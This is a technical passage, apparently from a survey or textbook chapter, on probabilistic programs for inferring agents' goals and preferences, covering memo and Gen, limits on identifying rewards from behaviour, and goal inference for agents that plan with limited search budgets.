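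Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, introduced a language called memo that does. In memo, every choice belongs to a named agent, and `thinks` contains one agent's model of another:

```
alice: thinks[
  bob: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=popularity(bar))
]
alice: chooses(bar in Bars,
               wpp=exp(E[10 if bar == bob.bar else 0]))
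```

Here `wpp` means "with probability proportional to", and `E` averages over Alice's uncertainty about Bob. If the programmer leaves out `E`, Alice's choice depends on something she cannot know, and memo reports an error instead of running the program.

memo computes posteriors by enumeration, which it compiles into operations on large arrays that a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out in parallel. The processor can therefore plan for many hypotheses at once. The documentation for memo reports speed-ups of 3,000 times or more, and its package page describes a 15-line POMDP solver that runs as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines. The first figure is for the most favourable cases, and MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* likewise limits it to "some cases". The results are also differentiable, so gradient descent can fit a model's parameters to data.

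This approach only works if every unknown has a finite number of values. A fine grid can approximate a continuous quantity, but the arrays grow with each added unknown. The developers recommend WebPPL or Gen for infinite sets of hypotheses, such as all the programs a grammar can generate, and Gen for custom sampling algorithms.

### Programmable inference

Gen, released in 2019, lets users write part of the inference algorithm as well as the model. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes this as Gen's main strength, since users can combine several strategies or design their own MCMC steps while Gen handles the lower-level details. It also describes Gen as harder for beginners than other languages, partly because Gen's SMC is not fully automatic.

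Every random choice in a Gen program has a name, and a trace records all the named choices in one run. In GenJAX, a version of Gen for GPUs, `simulate` runs a program and returns its trace, and `assess` computes the probability density of a given trace. Users can build their own algorithms from these basic operations. For example, if an agent has 1,000 possible goals and ten of them lie straight ahead, a user can write a proposal program that spends half its draws on those ten, so that each comes up about 50 times as often as under the prior. This wastes fewer particles on goals behind the agent. To keep the answer correct, the algorithm divides each particle's weight by the ratio of its goal's proposal probability to its prior probability. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a 2020 algorithm for agents that replan, adds custom steps of this kind to SMC.

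Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) measured GenJAX's speed in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*. GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds to estimate the bias of a coin from 50 tosses with 2,000 samples, compared with 0.105 for hand-written code and 0.151 for NumPyro, another language for GPUs. In a harder test, they tracked a robot on a known map from noisy measurements of its distance to the walls. Two versions of SMC with 200 particles took 51 and 135 milliseconds. A third version compared a grid of positions with the latest measurements, proposed positions near the best match, and needed only five particles. It took 2.4 milliseconds and was more accurate than the other two. All three ran in the same system, so the improvement came from the proposal.

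None of these tests includes an agent that plans, although tracking a robot resembles tracking an agent's beliefs or plans. GenJAX may be less suited to planning because it requires the number of loop iterations to be fixed before the program runs. A planner that searches until it finds a route therefore needs an upper limit, and every particle runs that many steps. When particles take different branches, GenJAX also computes both branches for every particle and discards the results it does not need.

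### Training a network in advance

Amortised inference moves most of the computation to a training phase. The observer repeatedly draws a goal from the prior and runs the agent program with it. A neural network then learns to predict the goal from the trajectory. For the agent on the number line, about 7 per cent of the training runs would consist of three moves to the right, and 76 per cent of those would have the goal 3, so a well-trained network would give that goal a probability of 0.76. Like rejection sampling, this method requires only that the agent program runs, but it uses every run. The trained network answers almost at once, so training is worthwhile if the observer will watch many agents in similar settings.

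A network that predicts the posterior directly passes on any mistakes it has learned. *GenSBI* (2026), a software library that trains such networks on scientific simulators, describes a pipeline in which MCMC refines the network's answer. This refinement again requires a likelihood, or at least an estimate of one. Cusumano-Towner's network only proposes waypoints, and the acceptance step corrects for bad proposals. A network may also need retraining when the map, the prior or the agent model changes, whereas with the other methods the observer can edit the program and run it again.

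## What behaviour cannot reveal about preferences, 2017–2026

An observer with unlimited computing power and a complete record of a person's behaviour may still be unable to tell what the person wants. If two hypotheses give every action the same probability in every state, no observation can change their relative odds from those in the prior, whichever algorithm computes the posterior. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would single out its true value. Utilities are not identifiable from choices alone, for reasons that differ in importance.

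### The unit of utility

Suppose the observer multiplies all of a softmax agent's utilities by c and divides α by c. On the last turn, each action's expected utility is just its utility, so it is multiplied by c. The product α · EU stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities. On the turn before, an action's expected utility is its own utility plus a weighted average of last-turn values. The utility and those values have all been multiplied by c, and the weights have not changed, so the expected utility is multiplied by c too. The same argument applies to every earlier turn.

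The woman at the donut shop still walks on with probability 0.86 if all her utilities are ten times as large and α is 0.1 instead of 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect: if a demonstrator is more random or less random than the learner assumes, the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant factor.

The observer can choose a unit by setting α to 1. This is harmless when predicting one person's choices in similar conditions, but not when comparing people. If two friends both want the last table at the cafe, their past choices cannot show whether one wants it ten times as much or chooses ten times as reliably.

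### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Rewards can also differ in more than their unit and still produce the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor γ, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves behaviour unchanged, because the additions along any path cancel except for the term from the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

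For example, suppose an agent halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, and it gets a reward of 8 the day after finishing a report. It would make the same choices if it instead got a reward of 4 immediately. But if the agent became patient and valued tomorrow's rewards as much as today's, it would turn down an alternative worth 5 in the first case and accept it in the second.

Another ambiguity arises when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose Alice, the hiker, slips on 10 per cent of her steps along the hilltop, and the observer infers that such a step has an average reward of −1. Many combinations of rewards have that average:

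| Reward for a safe step | Reward for slipping | Average if she slips 10% of the time | Average if she slips 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −2.22 | 10 | −1 | 3.9 |

Alice behaves identically under all three as long as the ground stays the same. If rain made her slip half the time, she would avoid the hilltop under the first and seek it out under the third. An observer who writes the reward as U(s, a), which does not depend on the outcome, has in effect chosen the middle row.

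Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a softmax agent with a known α, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among outcomes that preserves each action's average. This ambiguity does no harm in the original environment, because all such rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. If the agent always acts optimally, the observer learns which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare. If the transitions or the discount factor change, none of these agent models guarantees that a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward is also optimal for the true one.

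### Preferences or planning

The argument about units also works if c is −1. The cafe is then worth −3 to the woman, donuts −1 and each step 0.1, and α is −1, so she tends to choose whatever is worse for her. She still walks on with probability 0.86. A third woman might not care where she eats but walk on out of habit, also with probability 0.86. If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for these three explanations, those probabilities will be the same after a thousand walks.

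The programs described so far avoid this problem by allowing only positive values of α. Suppose instead that an observer thought the woman equally likely to be maximising or minimising her utility, and equally likely to prefer the cafe or the donuts. After seeing her walk past the shop once, this observer would still give each preference a probability of exactly 0.5.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove a general version of this result. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into a policy. Even if an observer knows the whole policy, any reward function is compatible with it, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward. Whatever a helper chooses to do, some compatible reward function makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst one available.

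Machine learning usually handles such ambiguity with a preference for simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this preference does not help:

1. A planner and reward that explain a policy also generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Three absurd explanations need only the policy and a little extra code. The agent may be indifferent and follow the policy anyway. It may get a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and greedily maximise that. Or it may get −1 for each of those actions and greedily minimise.
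3. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A realistic explanation has to contain more information, such as the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
5. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a realistic explanation adds almost nothing to its length.

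The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. The other steps depend on a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. But the fifth step is enough to rule out simplicity as a solution, because it leaves a person's preferences and their exact opposites about equally probable.

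Mindermann and Armstrong's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planning that observations cannot supply. They infer that people must share some of these, because people often agree about who is being irrational. A probabilistic program is a convenient place to state them, since readers can see the sign of α, the list of possible biases and the prior on utilities. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, build a general framework around this division, in which the observer imposes the normative factors and learns the descriptive ones from behaviour.

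This makes inference possible, but we cannot use the data to check the assumptions. One program might give Fred, who smokes every day, a high utility for smoking. Another might treat his craving as a bias, yet assign the same probability as the first program to each cigarette he smokes. Watching Fred for longer would not show which program is right.

### Accurate predictions and wrong values

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued in 2017 that a model can predict a person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about their values. Their example was someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict them all, but small errors elsewhere in it could easily make it less accurate than the first.

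The same thing can happen with likelihoods. Suppose the first model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.999 on each of the first 99 days and 0.01 on the last. Suppose the second is slightly wrong about how the person works and gives the recorded action a probability of 0.94 every day. With equal priors, the observer will consider the first model more than four times as probable. The observer would then predict that the person will keep doing the boring task even when a shortcut to the goal appears.

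Observing the person when a shortcut is available would expose that mistake. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many situations, but it doesn't follow that a helper should offer him cigarettes.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an observer could learn a person's biases from data instead of listing them in advance, and produced experimental evidence of this gap. The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Gradient descent can adjust either the network or the rewards to fit observed behaviour.

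Researchers tested two ways of excluding absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour. The first trains a planner, a model of how the agent plans, on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second starts with a planner trained to imitate optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together. Both assume that the agent plans in the same way across tasks. The simulated agents moved around 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically or misjudged their chance of slipping. Each kind was tested with and without softmax noise, making 12 kinds in all.

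The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards, and how well each method predicted an optimal agent's moves when the walls changed position.

| Method | Reward earned, average over 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
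| Network that assumes a softmax agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained first on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint training from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Joint training from scratch predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the value, earning the same 2.6 per cent for every kind of agent. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore the rewards, like the indifferent planner in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof. The exact planner recovered much more of the value but predicted moves poorly. Its accuracy was low partly because several moves are often equally good, so a planner can choose a different one without misunderstanding the goal.

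Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate one. That holds for their noise-free agents, but on the averages in the table both methods of learning the bias beat the exact planner, which earned only 8.7 per cent when the agent was optimal apart from softmax noise. All the agents were simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether real people plan consistently enough for either method.

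### Small errors in the agent model

Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), measured how much assuming the wrong bias harms reward inference. They simulated biased agents in random decision problems and in a driving environment, then inferred the agents' rewards using either the correct model of the bias or a model that assumes softmax choice. Inference was far less accurate with the softmax model. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

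Some biases help an observer who knows about them. The Naive agent's lapse on the way to the cafe let the observer infer both a lower and an upper limit on the cafe's value. An unbiased agent's walk straight there would have given only the lower limit.

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how fast the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming one concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible agent whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This agent differs from the model only around the observed actions, which hardly affects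 the overall distance between them but greatly changes the likelihood of those actions. Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely in practice.

The reassuring result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/κ) · D

D measures how much the real and assumed choice probabilities differ, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. κ is a lower limit on how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the reward parameters change. The bound requires κ to be above zero for both the real agent and the model. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla.

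The error bound for the woman at the donut shop depends heavily on κ. If donuts are worth 1 to her and the cafe is worth between 0 and 3, κ is about 0.12, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error in the cafe's value to about 0.4. If the cafe could be worth up to 10, κ falls to 0.00015 and the bound exceeds the whole range of possible values. She would walk on almost every time whether the cafe was worth 8 or 10, so a tiny error in her choice probabilities could correspond to a large error in the cafe's value.

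In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as agents underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a model to imitate them. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the assumed model was a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and this imitation, the inferred landing site became more accurate as the imitation's share grew. This is weaker support for improving human models than it appears, because the mixture was bound to end at the correct model of the players, while a researcher who adds a bias to a model may be moving away from the correct one.

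Skalse and Abate asked instead which errors an agent model can tolerate when the reward could be any function at all:

| Assumed agent | What the observer wants to learn | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The best policies | None |
| Softmax | The best policies | Any, if the real agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Softmax | The order of all policies | A wrong α only |
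| Maximum causal entropy | The order of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The second row is permissive, but it excludes the people who motivated models of bias. If Fred would be better off not smoking, he takes the worse action most often, as does someone who puts off a worthwhile task for eight days out of nine.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no error in the transition function or discount factor, however small, is safe. The hilltop example shows why. Suppose slipping is worth 10,000 to Alice and a safe step −1,112, so that the average is still about −1 when she slips 10 per cent of the time. If the true chance is 11 per cent, the average is about 110, so an error of one percentage point turns something she mildly dislikes into something she badly wants.

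Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can lead to large errors. The proof relies on almost indifferent agents, for whom a slight change in choice probabilities can reverse the inferred preference. They acknowledge that such agents are unlikely and that an observer could reasonably exclude them.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive limits on the harm from wrong transitions and discount factors. The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume a unique best explanation of the data and a κ above zero, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all rewards. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, since rewards with similar parameters can lead to very different behaviour. A program with a utility for each of three restaurants and a cost per step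 is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, and a sensible prior would rule out a strong preference for slipping. The program's results are more stable because the programmer's choice of utilities and prior already determines much of the answer.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error. The statistical model may be too limited to represent the agent's policy, which a more flexible model can fix. The agent may also not follow the assumed decision rule, in which case the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

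*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from rewards to the agent's beliefs about the world, and examines which actions remain possible after conditions change. If Bob has walked to the noodle shop only on days when it was open, his walks do not reveal whether he knows that it closes on Mondays. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, common in earlier work on human error, that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone still finding out what the restaurants are like may choose badly at first even if their tastes stay the same.

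### Evidence that removes an ambiguity

Each of the main remedies brings in information that behaviour in a single setting lacks.

| Added evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in varied environments | How reward divides among states and outcomes | The unit, and whether the agent maximises or minimises |
| Tasks with known rewards | The planner, including its biases and α | Whether the agent plans the same way in other tasks |
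| Comparisons or statements | How the person ranks particular outcomes | Whether to trust words or actions when they conflict |
| The agent's own program | Which of several planners it uses | What the program's variables mean |

Watching Alice in both dry weather and rain gives the observer two averages, −1 and −5, and therefore two equations in two unknowns. The only solution is 0 for a safe step and −10 for a slip. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a general result from 2022 that if the transition matrices of the environments are linearly independent, the learned reward transfers to new ones even when the observer cannot identify it completely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that when the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator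 performs. This result does not cover demonstrators who never err, because their choices show which action is better but not by how much.

Alice would act identically in every environment whether she was maximising her reward or minimising its negative, so varying the environment cannot reveal which she is doing. A task with a known goal would distinguish the two. If she has agreed to fetch a colleague who is waiting at the cafe, walking there is evidence that she acts in favour of her goals. Shah and colleagues' first method uses this kind of evidence, but it assumes that people plan alike across tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people may have special habits for particular tasks.

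Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data. Asking Alice whether she minds slipping would settle how reward is divided on the hilltop, but asking Fred whether he wants to smoke is less conclusive, because he says no and then smokes. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after careful reflection. Many people would accept that rule, but it is another normative assumption.

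Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate the last row of the table with a poker player who has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. A program for the first case calls if her estimated chance of winning is above a half, while a program for the second calls if it is below. Someone who could read her program would know what she wanted, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really was that, but a human brain has no such labels.

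## Goals of agents that replan and fail, 2020–2024

A softmax agent correctly computes the expected utility of every available action, and its only mistake is sometimes choosing a worse one. People often make mistakes in the planning itself. Someone who locks themselves out of the house meant to pull the door shut, but hadn't thought far enough ahead to remember the key.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues wrote an agent program that makes mistakes of this second kind. They wanted an observer to be able to recognise an agent's goal even when its plan had failed, because that is when the agent most needs help.

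### An agent with a limited search

The agent never works out a complete policy. It behaves as follows:

1. It draws a random budget, the number of states it will examine before it stops thinking.
2. It searches from its current state towards its goal until it finds the goal or uses up the budget.
3. It follows the resulting plan exactly, even if the plan stops well short of the goal.
4. When the plan runs out, or something happens that the plan did not anticipate, it draws a new budget and searches again.

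The original program runs in Gen. In the style of the earlier WebPPL examples, its central function looks like this:

```
var updatePlan = function(plan, time, state, goal) {
  if (covers(plan, time, state)) {
    return plan;
  } else {
    var budget = sample(searchBudget);
    return extend(plan, noisySearch(state, goal, budget));
  }
};
```

The budget η has a negative binomial distribution. Imagine a planner who tosses a weighted coin before examining each further state. The coin tells the planner to continue with probability q, and the planner stops when the coin has come up the other way r times. The probability of examining exactly η states is then

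P(η) = C(η + r − 1, η) · q^η · (1 − q)^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In most of their experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r to 2 and q to 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. The most probable budgets are 18 and 19. About 12 per cent of searches examine ten states or fewer, and about 4 per cent examine 100 or more. If r were 1, the most probable budget would be zero.

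The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. A* gives each state s a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a rough estimate, called a heuristic, of the cost still to come. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version chooses the next state with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

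When the search noise γ is 0.1, a state that scores one step worse than the best is about 22,000 times less likely to come next in the search. The search is therefore almost deterministic except for ties, and most of the agent's mistakes come from a small budget combined with a misleading heuristic.

For example, suppose a gem lies six steps ahead behind a locked door, the key lies three steps behind the agent, and the heuristic measures distance as if the door were open. Every square on the direct path to the door scores 6. The square one step back scores 1 + 7 = 8, and the square with the key scores 3 + 9 = 12. The search reaches the key only after examining all the squares with lower scores. If the budget runs out first, the agent walks towards the door and goes back for the key only when a later search finds it. A softmax agent with a high α would fetch the key at the start.

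### Rules for the agent's world

The planner needs a description of what each action requires and changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. PDDL describes a state as a list of facts and numbers, and an action by its preconditions and effects. A simplified rule for unlocking a door might read:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - key ?d - door)
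  :precondition (and (has ?k) (next-to ?d) (locked ?d))
  :effect (and (not (has ?k)) (not (locked ?d))))
```

To unlock a door, the agent must hold a key and stand next to the door. Unlocking opens the door and uses up the key. A goal is also a fact, such as the agent having the blue gem.

The same agent program can navigate a maze or stack blocks because only the rules change. Planning software can also derive a heuristic from the rules. One common method estimates how many actions each part of the goal requires, while ignoring any facts that actions make false. This heuristic doesn't account for a key being usable only once, or a block becoming unreachable under another block, so it tends to mislead an agent with a small budget.

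### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The observer has to infer a goal from the path of such an agent. As with Cusumano-Towner's path planners, the probability of a plan is hard to compute. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) avoids the calculation by running the agent program forwards. It is a form of SMC in which each particle contains a goal, a partial plan and an imagined agent that follows the plan:

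1. SIPS draws a goal for each particle from the prior.
2. At each time step, it moves every imagined agent one step along its plan. It runs a new search only for particles whose plans have run out or no longer apply.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given where the imagined agent now is.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples before the next observation.
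5. After resampling, it tries to change each particle with an MCMC step, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call rejuvenation.

The posterior probability of a goal is the fraction of the total weight on particles with that goal. A plan ten actions long needs no further search for ten steps, so the observer does most of its computation only as the agent moves. Bayesian IRL, by contrast, computes the values of states for every goal before observing any behaviour.

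The third step heavily penalizes small errors in position. The observation model treats the agent's recorded position as accurate to within about a quarter of a square, so an imagined agent one square away from the real one has its weight multiplied by e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, relative to one in the right place. A particle with the right goal but a slightly different route therefore loses nearly all its weight at once.

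Rejuvenation repairs some of this damage in two ways. The first is to propose a different goal, favouring goals near the agent's current position, and simulate a new history for it, which can bring back a goal that resampling had eliminated. The second is to keep the goal, find roughly where the simulated path diverged from the observed one, and replan from there.

### Two walks through the maze

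In the game Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent has to collect one of three coloured gems in a maze, and each key disappears after opening one door. In the first walk, the agent wants the blue gem, which requires two keys. It picks up one key, which it would not need for the red gem, so the yellow gem becomes more likely to be the goal. It then ignores a second key and unlocks a door, which makes yellow more likely still.

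When the agent turns back for the second key, SIPS switches to favouring the blue gem. An agent that wanted the yellow gem would have no reason to return, while one that wanted the blue gem could easily have missed the key in a short planning search. Bayesian IRL keeps giving yellow a high probability because a softmax agent fairly often undoes its own steps. A method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner is also slow to switch, because it heavily penalises extra length and every route to the blue gem that includes the agent's steps so far is much longer than the best one.

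In the second walk, the agent's plan fails. The agent picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem, so SIPS rules out red. It then ignores two more keys that it needs and spends its only key on the first door guarding the blue gem, which it can no longer reach. SIPS settles on blue as the goal and stays with it, because a limited search with a heuristic that ignores doors would often lead to this mistake.

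Bayesian IRL favours the red gem throughout, and its posterior stops changing once the agent can no longer reach any gem. The method based on Ramírez and Geffner rules out the red gem earlier but then returns to equal probabilities for all three gems, because it compares the costs of completed plans and the failed agent can no longer complete one.

### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains, including Taxi, in which a driver takes a passenger from one place to another. Two others come from Ramírez and Geffner. In Block Words, an agent stacks letters to spell one of five possible words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker has 20 possible sets of attacks on up to ten servers.

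The baselines for SIPS were two versions of Bayesian IRL. Most of the domains have too many states for exact value iteration, the usual method for computing expected utilities, so the first version updated randomly chosen states, up to 250,000 times. The second was given all the test trajectories in advance and updated only the states that appeared in them. No real observer could have this information, but the second version shows how well the softmax model can perform when planning is not the obstacle.

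The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through, with the average time per step in brackets.

| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with trajectories in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.0 s) |
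| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.91 (4.2 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.0 s) |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in the maze and in Intrusion Detection because its planner, value iteration, had not found routes to the goals. In Taxi, which is small enough for value iteration to work, SIPS was ahead a quarter and half of the way through the journey, but Bayesian IRL overtook it late in the journey. At the three-quarter point, the version of Bayesian IRL with privileged information ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains.

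SIPS's advantage was clearer in the probability it gave the true goal. In the maze, that probability averaged 0.61 three quarters of the way through, against 0.42 for the privileged version. A quarter of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of runs but gave it an average probability of only 0.37, so many of those rankings must have depended on small differences in probability.

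The test data also favoured SIPS. Some trajectories were optimal, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the rest with the replanning agent that SIPS assumes, using the same settings. For those trajectories, Bayesian IRL used the wrong model of the agent. However, SIPS ran without rejuvenation in these tests, because that step is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm down.

The running times also need to be compared with care, because SIPS ran in Julia and Bayesian IRL in Python, on different computers. The number of states each method visited is a safer comparison. In the maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states, ordinary Bayesian IRL about 250,000 and the privileged version about 10,000. An initial calculation of nearly an hour took up almost all of Bayesian IRL's time, but an observer watching many agents in the same maze could reuse it. After that calculation, each step took 0.12 seconds,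 compared with 0.70 for SIPS.

The strongest competitor to SIPS, a method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner, appears only in the supplement. On the non-optimal trajectories, it ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point in 83 per cent of maze runs, compared with 70 per cent for SIPS, and in every run in the other three domains. It took three to twelve times as long per step as SIPS. The case for SIPS therefore rests on its speed and its handling of failed plans, though most of the test domains do not allow plans to fail.

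### People as judges and as planners

In a pilot study, people watched ten maze trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, and every six steps rated how likely each gem was to be the agent's goal. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the privileged version of Bayesian IRL. The main text reports eight participants, but the supplement reports five. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the trajectories to show notable mistakes, so the study is stronger evidence that SIPS matches human inferences from such mistakes than from ordinary behaviour.

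Other tests used behaviour that broke the model's assumptions. When its settings matched the agents', SIPS ranked the true goal first in 73 per cent of maze runs at the three-quarter point. This fell to 53 per cent when the agents had an average budget of only 8 states and SIPS was still set to 38. SIPS scored 73 per cent on the same kind of agent when set to the right budget, so the wrong setting caused the drop. When the agents used a better heuristic than the one set in SIPS, the figure rose to 90 per cent.

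In Block Words, the figure fell from 87 to 43 per cent when agents used a very crude heuristic. SIPS did no better when it assumed the same heuristic, which suggests that the agents were too erratic.

Five people each carried out 30 tasks with goals the researchers had assigned. SIPS identified the goal in 79 per cent of the maze runs and 73 per cent of the Block Words runs. This is the best evidence that the method works on real planners. But the researchers recorded a run only after the person had reached the goal, so these results provide little evidence about people whose plans fail.

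### Misspellings and slips

The 2020 agent always carries out its plan and never forgets its goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) added two further kinds of mistake. At each step, the agent has a small probability of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as "paer" for "pear", or of recovering from an earlier confusion. It also has a separate small probability of performing a random action instead of the one it planned.

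Eighteen people judged 16 trajectories in the maze, and another 27 each judged ten out of 16 in Block Words. The full model's correlation with the average judgement was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than for a softmax model or any version of the full model with one kind of mistake removed.

When the agent stacked letter blocks to spell "paer", participants concluded that it wanted to spell "pear". The softmax model gave "reap" a higher probability because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In one maze run, the agent used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem. Participants still recognised that it wanted the red gem, but the softmax model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach.

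The full model helps most when a mistake is long or irreversible. On maze runs with accidental actions, the softmax model did slightly better. It also did well on planning mistakes in Block Words, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which look much like random slips.

Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same judgements they used to evaluate it. They found that the full model did well across most settings, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its performance. But the best α for the softmax model in the maze was 0.125, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have fitted better.

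People may also allow for a mistake without being able to identify it. When asked, participants noticed a mistake in 81 per cent of the maze runs that contained one and 70 per cent of the Block Words runs. In Block Words, they correctly identified accidental actions only 20 per cent of the time.

### Budgets for other algorithms

A limited budget can apply to any procedure that improves its answer as it runs. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one but switches to the blue one when the route to the orange one becomes hard to work out, even if the orange star is no further away than before. A softmax model cannot explain the switch because its choices depend only on the values of the actions.

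Their model gives each agent, or group of agents, a probability distribution over budgets n, and averages over it:

P(a | s) = Σ_n P(n) · P(a | s, R, n)

Here R is the reward and the last term is the agent's choice after n steps of computation. An algorithm that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps, so computing the whole sum takes about as long as computing the term for the largest budget. Jacob and colleagues fit the most probable reward and budget distribution, without computing a full posterior.

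Jacob and colleagues first simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. The budget model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of new moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. The comparison favours the budget model because that model generated the data. The softmax model also did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time with four possible moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so recovering an agent's budget did not guarantee recovering its rewards.

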